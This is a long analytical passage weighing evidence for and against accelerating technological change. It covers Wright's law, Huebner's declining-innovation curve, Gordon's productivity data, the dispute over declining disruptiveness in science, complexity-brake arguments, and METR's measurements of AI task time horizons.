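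Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially. If total production is proportional to e^(gt) and cost to e^(−mt), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. When production stops growing, Moore's law predicts that cost will keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts a slowdown. Nagy and colleagues had few technologies whose yearly production fell much, so their sample provides little evidence about stalls like Concorde's, in which customers disappeared.

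The forecasts become much less certain the further ahead they look. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond treated progress as a random walk with a trend. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If forecasters estimate the trend from m past changes, the average squared error after τ years should be proportional to τ + τ²/m. With five past changes, this expression equals 1.2 after one year and 100 after twenty, so the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. When they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the model matched the errors in more than 6,000 test forecasts.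 They concluded that trends sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

Farmer and Lafond's study of technology costs is the best reply to a list of stalled technologies, but it dropped 13 of its original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen significantly. That was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve, but a forecaster in 1965 could not have known that nuclear power would be among the 13. The sample is also weighted toward chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the remaining 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil shock raised the price of the industry's raw materials.

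Costs have fallen at very different rates. At the average rates Farmer and Lafond report, the cost of a transistor halved about every 17 months and the cost of milk about every 35 years. Both trends are exponential, but only the one for transistors resembles the progress that singularity writers describe.

The test forecasts also provide some evidence about acceleration. They extend the recent rate of improvement into the future, so if technologies generally accelerated, actual progress should exceed them by a growing margin. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Over longer forecasts, for which they had less data, progress was slightly slower than predicted. However, they cite studies of computing over longer periods that found faster-than-exponential improvement, which makes computing a poor guide to technology in general.

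## Has the rate of innovation already peaked?

Falling costs show how fast existing technologies improve, but not how often people invent new ones. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons laboratory, tried to count new technologies and concluded that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873.

### Huebner's count

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) defined the rate of innovation as the number of important technological developments per year divided by world population. He asked whether technology is approaching an economic limit, beyond which further advances are possible but not worth their cost. For example, engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, but it would never pay for itself.

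He reasoned that without a limit, each new technology gives people more to build on, so the rate per person should rise exponentially. With a limit and a constant population, the rate should follow a bell curve that peaks halfway to the limit.

His data came from a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, which lists 8,583 events. He used the 7,198 since the Dark Ages, which he took to end in 1453. Because population growth distorts the bell curve, he let its height and width depend on P, the world population in billions. The rate r in year t is then

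r = k₁P^k₂ exp{−k₃[P^k₂(t − μ)]²}.

The best fit had k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. This curve peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century. Adding up P × r over all time gives the total number of events that will ever happen, which Huebner took as the economic limit. By this calculation, technology stood at 85% of its limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. US patents per person gave a later peak, in 1916.

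List-makers tend to forget old events, but this cannot explain the result, because it would make recent decades look more inventive. Bunch and Hellemans also list 37 events involving space shuttle missions, which Huebner thought made his estimate of the decline too low. However, a book has limited space, so its compilers may have set a higher standard for recent centuries, when there was more to choose from.

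### What happens without the denominator

Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. Multiplying his fitted rate by world population shows how many more:

| Year | World population, billions | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 23 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 41 |
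| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 (projected) | 7.9 | 2.9 | 23 |

On Huebner's own curve, the yearly total of innovations kept rising until about 1980. Between 1900 and 2000 it rose by about 40%, while the rate per person fell by 62%. Huebner also considered dividing the total by world output per person, which would give a fall of 85% over the same century.

The fall in the rate per person is weak evidence of a limit. For comparison, Huebner fitted an exponential curve with no limit to the years before 1873. On that curve, the level of technology and the amount added each year both double about every hundred years. But world population rose 3.8-fold in the twentieth century, so the yearly addition per person would have fallen by 47% even without a limit. By 2004 the two curves had barely separated, with the limited one at 85% and the unlimited one at 90%.

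Modis raised a different problem with the denominator in *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), arguing that innovators are a shrinking share of the world's population. If that share fell from 30% to 15%, Huebner's rate would halve even if every innovator stayed as productive.

Newer data support Modis's premise that innovation comes from a small part of the world. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify 54,079 innovations up to 1999 in English Wikipedia. Over the past three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people accounted for half of innovations. Innovations per person stagnated in Britain after the first Industrial Revolution and in Germany after the 1930s, but rose substantially in the United States over two centuries.

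That American rise is hard to reconcile with a peak in 1916. But Wikipedia may cover recent inventions more thoroughly than old ones, and Buera and colleagues stopped at 1999 partly because the record of later inventions may be incomplete.

### Did the forecasts come true?

Nobody can check directly whether technology reached 90% of its limit in 2018, because the only estimate of the limit comes from the curve itself. But the forecast implies that people invented a third of all remaining technology between 2004 and 2018, as the share left to invent fell from 15% to 10%.

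Huebner also forecast that from 2024 the rate would fall below three events per year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. He told Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages, because a larger population would still produce far more innovations. The table supports this, since the projected total for 2024 equals the total in 1873, when the rate supposedly peaked.

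With about 8.1 billion people alive in 2024, the forecast allows for at most 24 events that year. Nobody seems to have extended Bunch and Hellemans's list that far, so whether the forecast held depends on what counts as an event. If separate shuttle missions count, then 2024 had several events in spaceflight alone, including the first landing on the Moon by a private company, the first commercial spacewalk, the first samples from the Moon's far side and the first catch of a returning rocket booster by its launch tower. By that standard the forecast almost certainly failed. It might hold under a stricter standard, but that would also exclude many of the older events on which the curve is based.

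Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting* that patents per person had fallen to half of their peak by 1985 but recovered to 75% of it by 1999. Smart added newer data and found that they were already back to 95%. In 2019, US residents received about 167,000 invention patents, or roughly 510 per million people, more than in any year Huebner studied. The patent data therefore no longer follow the bell curve Huebner saw.

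This doesn't prove that Americans have become more inventive, because the number of patents also depends on patent law and company strategy. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues tried to separate important patents from trivial ones by comparing their wording. A patent scores highly if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Their index of breakthroughs from 1840 to 2010 has several waves, including one that began in the 1980s, so it doesn't fit a single peak in 1916 either.

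Huebner suggested that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in technology, and he named artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again.

### Innovation under the hood

Kurzweil dismissed the study because it used "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events". The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the lists of milestones he used as evidence of acceleration in *The Singularity Is Near*, published the same year.

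Adler reports that Smart accepted the findings but argued that innovation only seems to be slowing, because more and more of it happens "under the hood", in computing processes that people do not notice. A historian might list the car as one major invention, although the technology in a Toyota Prius is very different from that in a Model T. Smart added that designing and building a modern car takes a vast amount of computation, made up of steps too small and abstract for anyone to call innovations.

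Huebner replied that it doesn't matter whether people or machines produce an innovation, and that if historians of technology cannot see it, it is probably minor. But historians can overlook important changes for a long time. The shipping container transformed world trade from the 1950s onwards, but for decades few people outside the industry considered it a major invention.

Smart's reply is testable if hidden innovations have visible effects. A researcher could choose in advance several qualities people want in a car, such as safety, fuel economy and a low price, and measure how much each improved in every decade since the Model T. If hidden innovation is accelerating, the percentage improvement per decade should rise even as the number of famous car inventions falls. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler made a similar suggestion when he told Adler that researchers could track capabilities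 such as transport speed and the cost of computation, and he noted that some had followed exponential trends and some had not.

In the MetaFilter discussion *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), a commenter called quadog quoted Smart's review of Huebner's paper. In the review, Smart also suggested that people with enough housing and transport turn to innovations in entertainment, status and self-esteem. These are real benefits, but this explanation is much harder to test, because if the gains have moved to areas that nobody can measure, nobody can tell whether they are accelerating.

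### Gordon's productivity record

Total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by additional labour and capital, should capture hidden innovations, at least when they help businesses produce more. If labour earns 70% of income and capital 30%, and labour grows by 1% a year and capital by 3%, then labour contributes 0.7 points to growth and capital 0.9. If output grows by 3%, the remaining 1.4 points are total factor productivity growth. Ip (2016), in *The Economy's Hidden Problem*, describes this remainder as the contribution of innovation and reports that it peaked in the United States in the 1950s, at 3.4% a year.

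Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, assembled the best-known case that this growth has slowed for good. His 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, gives these averages for the United States:

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 years |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 years |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 years |
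| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 years |

Gordon attributes the fast growth before 1970 to a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing. These inventions took decades to reach most homes and workplaces, and many of their benefits could come only once. A household that already has running water cannot get the same gain again from better taps. Computers and the internet produced a second, weaker burst of growth that lasted about ten years. In a newspaper essay discussed in Physics Today's *Is innovation inevitably slowing down, rendering economic growth prospects “dismal”?* (2013), Gordon argued that the days of robust growth from big inventions were over.

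Productivity growth slowed in the same decades in which computing power per dollar rose fastest. If better computers had accelerated the rest of technology, productivity growth should have risen. This is stronger evidence against general acceleration than Huebner's count, because nobody has to decide which inventions matter.

Critics answer that official statistics miss much of what modern technology provides. A free map on a phone adds little to measured output, even if it replaces a paper map that people used to buy. That is true, but it can explain the slowdown only if the missing share has grown. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the statistics would have had to miss about $2.7 trillion of American output in 2015 alone to account for the slowdown since 2004, far more than most estimates of what free internet services were worth to their users.

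A better objection to Gordon's forecast is that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Factories needed decades to reorganise around electric motors, so productivity growth could be low today even if an important new technology already exists, because businesses have yet to learn to use it. The productivity record is therefore stronger evidence against past acceleration than against future growth.

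### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Productivity statistics are a poor measure of progress in basic science, whose benefits may take decades to reach the economy. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) instead used citations to look for a slowdown in innovation. They argued that if a discovery replaces earlier knowledge, later researchers are likely to cite it without citing the work it built on.

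For each paper or patent, they looked at later works published within five years and calculated

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R).

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If F = 6, B = 4 and R = 10, the score is 2/20, or 0.1. The score ranges from −1, when every work counted cites both the paper and its references, to 1, when every work counted cites the paper but none of its references.

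Between 1945 and 2010, average scores fell by 92% for papers in the social sciences and by 100%, to about zero, in the physical sciences. For patents, the fall between 1980 and 2010 ranged from 79% in computing and communications to 92% in drugs and medicine. The number of highly disruptive works, however, stayed roughly constant. As with Huebner's rate, the result depends heavily on the denominator, because the same number of breakthroughs is a smaller share of a growing literature.

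Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that many of the top scores resulted from missing data. If the database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the top score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had left about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score off the graphs, though they remained in the averages. Most of the top scorers whose records the critics could inspect had no listed references. The critics looked up random samples of those works and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work, which the database had failed to record.

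These errors were more common in older records. Suppose 40% of the papers from an early year have no recorded references and score 1, while the rest average zero, so the average for that year is 0.40. If better record-keeping later cuts the share to 4%, the average falls by 90% although science hasn't changed. When Holst and colleagues removed the scores of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

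Economists Macher, Rutzer and Weder found a related problem in the patent half of the study, which ignored citations to patents granted before 1976. As a result, patents from around 1980 seemed to have few predecessors, so they looked more disruptive than they were.

Changes in citation habits can also lower the scores. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that the number of citations keeps growing. If a later paper has a 1% chance of citing any given reference in a study, its chance of citing at least one is about 10% if the study has ten references and 33% if it has forty. The study with forty references will look less disruptive, however original it is. According to the *Peer Review File*, a referee doubted before publication that scores from different decades were comparable.

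### Where the dispute stands

*Nature*, which had published the original study, printed the criticism and a reply on 12 August 2026. The critics had by then softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". In the announcement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel, they still said that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, but added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

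Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains even when they use their critics' data, exclusions and statistical model. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, they consider this remaining decline substantial because it is as big as the difference in score between a typical paper and a Nobel prizewinner's. They also found that a fifth of the works in the critics' dataset were non-research items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books, which often have no references to record.

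Both sides could be right about the size of the decline, because the critics compare what remains of it with the original fall of around 90%, while Park and colleagues compare it with the difference between ordinary and outstanding papers. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), an earlier reply by Park and colleagues, includes an analysis that adjusts separately for papers without recorded references. The adjusted score for 1969 is only about 0.013 below that for 1945, on a scale from −1 to 1. That difference may be statistically solid, but it is much smaller than the decline first reported.

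Park and colleagues can also point to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Park, Leahey and Funk co-authored. It catalogued 105 studies of papers, patents, products, legal cases, music and art, and found that most of the evidence points towards a decline. The studies that do not rely on citations are the most useful, because studies that share a database or an index can share its errors.

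The two sides still disagree about the data. Park and colleagues used Web of Science, a commercial database they could not share, and their critics relied partly on a free alternative. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that the critics say they reconstructed the original analysis, while Funk says they did so improperly. Curry and Waltman (2026) did not take a side in *Disruption eruption* and blamed closed data and a three-year publishing delay for prolonging the argument. By late October, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, saw signs of a possible compromise but no full resolution.

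For now, the near-total collapse in the original study is not credible as a measurement of science, though a smaller decline may be real. Even if the decline were undisputed, disruption might be the wrong thing to measure. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. Among Park and colleagues' own examples, the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, but a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Sham scores −0.22, although it helped to found a method of calculating the behaviour of electrons that won Kohn a Nobel Prize. Later researchers kept citing the earlier theory alongside it, which lowered its score but did not make it a minor advance.

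### What can "rate of innovation" mean?

This difficulty predates all of these studies. In *Some Difficulties in Measuring Inventive Activity*, Sanders (1962) reviewed research inputs, productivity and patents, and judged none of the measures then in use satisfactory even as a crude guide.

Whether innovation has peaked depends partly on how its rate is measured. A hypothetical world could start with 1,000 major inventions and add exactly ten a year for a century, while its population grows fourfold and its annual output of scientific papers grows fiftyfold. The number of inventions per year would stay constant, but the annual number per person would fall by 75% and the number per paper by 98%. The stock of inventions would grow by 1% in the first year but by only about 0.5% in the last, because each year's ten inventions would be added to a larger total.

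Someone could cite any of the three falling figures as evidence that innovation had peaked, even though inventions kept arriving as often as before. But the law of accelerating returns would still be false in this world, because it requires the number of inventions per year, or the importance of each one, to keep rising. Critics of accelerating change therefore don't need to show that innovation has peaked, which is the much harder task Huebner took on.

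## Does growing complexity slow further progress?

According to Kurzweil's law, each advance makes the next one easier, but several critics argue that it also makes the next one harder by adding to what people must understand, learn and maintain. They use "complexity" for different things, from the wiring of a brain to the number of institutions in an empire, and they disagree about whether it slows or reverses progress.

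### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that faster hardware would not produce human-level AI by 2045 without the right software. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they saw three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.

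Allen and Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows scientific progress. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They claimed that evolution and experience have individually refined every circuit in the brain, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors. Kling thought the brake also applied to cancer research and macroeconomics. A reader objected that a new theory can make the world simpler to understand, as Newton's did.

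Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports an estimate by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. He calculated that working out all the possible interactions among 2 million neurons in the visual cortex would take about 10 million years if researchers' methods improved at the pace of Moore's law. This is a worst case, since most neurons never interact directly.

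In *Kurzweil responds*, published a week after the essay, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. His main objection was that evolution cannot have designed every circuit separately, because the genome is too small to hold the plans. He estimates that the genome contains about 50 million bytes of information after compression. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and recording which of 86 billion neurons each one reaches would take about 36 bits per connection, or 450 trillion bytes in all. The genome must therefore encode general rules that apply many times. Kurzweil concluded that scientists need to understand the repeated modules, not every cell.

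The biologist P. Z. Myers had already attacked this argument in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). Myers argued that interactions between cells as a brain develops add information that the genome does not contain. Similarly, nobody could infer the complexity of all the software that runs on an Intel processor by counting its transistors.

Kurzweil is right that the genome cannot specify each connection in the brain, but a short description can still be very hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, yet guessing it by trial and error would take far longer than the age of the universe. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) contrasts brain research with the Human Genome Project, one of Kurzweil's favourite examples of exponential progress. Each stretch of DNA was about as hard to read as the last, so faster machines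 were enough to finish the job, whereas brain research may become harder as it goes on.

Some supporters of the singularity proposed avoiding this problem by copying brains. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that scanning lets engineers simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. Kurzweil agreed with them on this point. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he said that researchers would need to understand how types of neurons work and how the brain's modules connect. The complexity brake could therefore slow his route to AI, at least in part.

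Engineers eventually took something close to the third route, building today's language models by training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text, without a detailed theory of the brain. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it has been a poor guide to AI. Even in neuroscience it implies slower progress, not a halt, and Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might one day occur. More researchers, human or artificial, could speed up the mapping of neurons, which is easy to divide among them, but they would help less with combining the results into a theory.

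### Eighteen times the effort for the same Moore's law

The complexity brake is hard to measure, but economists can measure how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

For Moore's law, they took the growth rate as a steady 35% a year, or one doubling every two years. To measure effort, they added up the relevant research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers, then divided the total by the average pay of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

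Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same. Each researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971, and research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year. Depending on which spending is counted, industry-wide estimates of the rise in effort range from 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold rise, but this is a poor guide to the industry because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

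These numbers conflict with Kurzweil's equations. In his model where the budget N grows, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to N, so 18 times as much research spending should have made chips improve 18 times as fast.

Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in most of the other fields they examined:

| Field | Period | Time for research productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 13 years |
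| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 7 or 11 years |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 11 or 21 years |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 21 years, or no decline |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 20 years |
| Listed US firms, by sales | three decades from 1980 | 6 years |

The crops have two results each because the researchers measured effort in two ways.

Research productivity in the US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Research effort has risen 23-fold over that period, but productivity growth has not risen. These figures include new fields, so they count against a possible defence of stacked S-curves, which is that new fields keep research as a whole productive even though every field becomes exhausted.

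To compare fields, Bloom and colleagues use the equation

(dA/dt)/A = αA^(−β)S,

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress becomes harder. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Each doubling of chip density therefore makes further growth at the same rate only about 15% harder (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), while each doubling of the economy's productivity makes it more than ten times harder (2^3.4 ≈ 10.6). Chips are the field where progress becomes harder most slowly. Their research productivity fell fast because the industry advanced so far, which it did by paying for ever more research.

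Under this equation, complexity never stops progress. If effort S stopped growing, the growth rate g would decline as g₀/(1 + βg₀t), where g₀ is its starting value. The growth rate of chip density would halve after about 14 years, and that of the economy's productivity, starting from 1.5% a year, after about 20. To keep the growth rate constant, effort has to grow at β times the growth rate of technology, or about 5% a year for the economy. Permanently doubling the growth rate would require an immediate doubling of effort, followed by growth in effort of about 10% a year. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long, but the number of AI systems might. The philosopher David Thorstad nevertheless counts falling research productivity as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

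Critics dispute what the figures measure. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation. This is a serious objection to the economy-wide result, but it does not affect the result for chips, which relies on transistor counts. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms now get more patents from each unit of research, but that their growth has declined, controlling for patents. An article in *Asterisk* magazine suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

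Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the question that matters for accelerating change, because the law of accelerating returns fails even if firms produce plenty of ideas but get less growth from them. But the cause might not be complexity. For example, they mention that established firms may be spending more on research that only protects their market position.

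### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones offers an explanation that does depend on complexity, meaning how much a person must learn before inventing anything. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, adds that a newcomer must first climb the giants' backs, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates. People can respond by studying longer, which leaves less time for research, or by specialising, which makes them depend on colleagues.

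Jones looked for both responses in US patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. Jones also collected the birth dates of some 56,000 inventors from a public website and found that the age at first invention rose by about eight months per decade. He limited that comparison to people who first appeared in the records between ages 25 and 35, because he could not tell from the data whether older inventors had patented something before 1975.

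The average age at first invention was about 29 in 31 of 36 fields, although a simple version of the theory would predict that inventors start later in fields with more to learn. Jones explains this by career choice. If one field required much more study for the same income, fewer people would enter it, so people end up studying for about as long in every field and specialise more narrowly where there is more to know. Team size varies between fields as this predicts, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

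In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge reduces each person's contribution, but a growing population can keep technology advancing. The model therefore predicts slower growth for a given number of researchers, which is one way to interpret Huebner's suggestion that the human brain sets the limit.

Artificial researchers could largely escape the burden of knowledge. Jones's argument assumes that every researcher is born knowing almost nothing and learns slowly, as people do. Once an AI model has learned a field, engineers can copy it thousands of times without training each copy, and one model can learn many fields. But copying would not help if research is becoming harder because people have already made the easy discoveries. Bloom's figures cannot separate that cause from the burden of knowledge.

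### When complexity costs more than it brings

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter applied diminishing returns to whole societies in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He used "complexity" to mean the number of different social roles, institutions and rules. Societies add officials, soldiers and specialists to solve problems, and they usually start with the solutions that take the fewest resources and work best. Later additions take more resources and achieve less. Eventually a society uses so much to maintain itself that it has no reserves for a crisis, and many of its members would be better off in a simpler one. It is then vulnerable to collapse, which Tainter defined as a rapid loss of complexity.

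Rome was Tainter's fullest example. Early conquests paid for themselves. The Romans seized the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC and stopped taxing their own citizens, and the annexation of Pergamon a generation later roughly doubled the state's revenue. But plunder came only once, while Rome had to pay for garrisons and governors every year. After the Romans conquered their richest neighbours, they had to meet these costs mostly from farming. Emperors from Nero onwards put less silver in the coins, and by about AD 270 the main silver coin was less than 5% silver. Diocletian and Constantine then enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them. In Tainter's account, Romans were by then paying far more to keep the same territory, and the western empire collapsed in the fifth century.

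The main criticism of Tainter's theory is that nobody can measure the return on a society's complexity. Without such a measure, people may infer from a collapse that returns must have fallen, which makes the theory circular. The Roman evidence is also disputed. The historian Peter Heather argued in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) that much of the countryside was flourishing in the fourth century, and that invaders brought down the west. The eastern empire had similar institutions and lasted almost a thousand years longer. Tainter replied that it survived by simplifying its army and administration. But those reforms came in the seventh century, so they cannot explain why only the west fell in the fifth.

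Tainter is the only writer in this debate who predicts outright decline. He is also the least optimistic about hiring more researchers, because a society has to feed, train and organise them. In 2010 he, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo reported that patents per inventor had fallen by more than a fifth since 1974, though this measure can fall simply because teams are growing. He accepts that a major innovation or a new source of energy can raise returns for a time. Cheap artificial researchers might also do so, if their discoveries were worth more than the chips, electricity and supervision they required.

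### Hard problems and fast machines

The last argument depends on how hard the problem is, since some problems need far more computing as they get bigger. Suppose a computer can now solve a problem with 50 items in a day. The next table shows the largest problem that faster computers could solve in a day.

| Doublings of speed | If each extra item doubles the work | If work grows with the cube of size | If work grows with the square of size |
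|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 504 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 70 | 5,080 | 51,200 |
| 40 | 90 | 516,000 | 52 million |

If each added item doubles the work needed to solve a problem, exponentially faster computers bring only steady progress, with one more item handled in the same time whenever computer speed doubles. If the work grows as the square or cube of the problem's size, progress is still exponential, but the size that can be handled in a given time takes two or three times as long to double as computer speed does.

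*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by Gwern, quotes essays in which the writer Ramez Naam used this reasoning to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as those humans. That is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence, so the explosion would fizzle out.

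Gwern points out that the AI could do better than that by copying itself. In a more sensible model, the AI starts from its own design. Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes I² units of work in total, and that an AI at that level does I units a year. Then d(I²)/dt = I, so dI/dt = ½, and intelligence grows at a constant rate rather than exploding. Starting from level 1, the first doubling takes two years, the second four and the third eight.

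Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, as Gwern notes. If the AI's computing power grew as e^(gt), the equation would become dI/dt = ½e^(gt), and intelligence would again grow exponentially. But if the total work rose as e^I instead of I², even exponentially growing computing power would yield roughly linear gains. The outcome depends on how hard it is to improve intelligence, which nobody has measured.

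Gwern replies more broadly that a problem's hardness has little to do with what AI could achieve in practice, partly because approximate answers are often enough. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a classic hard problem. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. Naam's own example was protein folding, where exact simulation can be exponentially difficult. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately by learning from known structures instead.

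People can also avoid a hard problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines on the floor. Intelligence agencies rarely need to guess an encryption key, because they can steal it or tamper with the computer that holds it.

Small advantages can matter greatly too. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a lot by removing the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that a leading program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would have won about 99.8% of five-game matches. The second figure depends on treating the score as a chance of winning, which ignores draws, but a modest edge does become decisive over repeated contests.

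Hardness also limits both humans and machines, so it is no reason to expect machines to stay near the human level. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold suggested that mathematicians need not worry about a lack of work because some mathematical problems are so hard. Gwern replied that Go is also very hard in this technical sense, yet programs had already beaten the best human players.

These replies refute the claim that hard problems would keep AI weak or unimportant, but they give less support to the law of accelerating returns. Finding an approximate method can bring a huge gain, yet the law holds only if such gains keep coming without slowing.

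We should therefore expect hard problems to slow progress on some tasks, but not to stop or reverse it. Extra researchers could offset the slowdown only by using different methods. If each added item doubles the work, a thousand times as many AI systems checking possibilities could handle about ten more items, while a single system that found a good approximation could handle millions more.

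## Does progress in artificial intelligence show acceleration?

The length of software task that AI models can complete has been doubling in less and less time. This is the best current evidence for accelerating change, and it counts against the claim that growing complexity slows every kind of progress. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers measured the trend and whether it extends beyond software.

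### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models, usually six times each. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve of the form

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β],

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, p is one half.

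OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task and would reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

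A model's time horizon reflects how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. The people METR timed were new to each project, so someone who already knew the code might have finished much sooner.

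### From seven months to 3.6

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about 50 minutes in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At the old rate, the horizon would have reached only about six hours by then.

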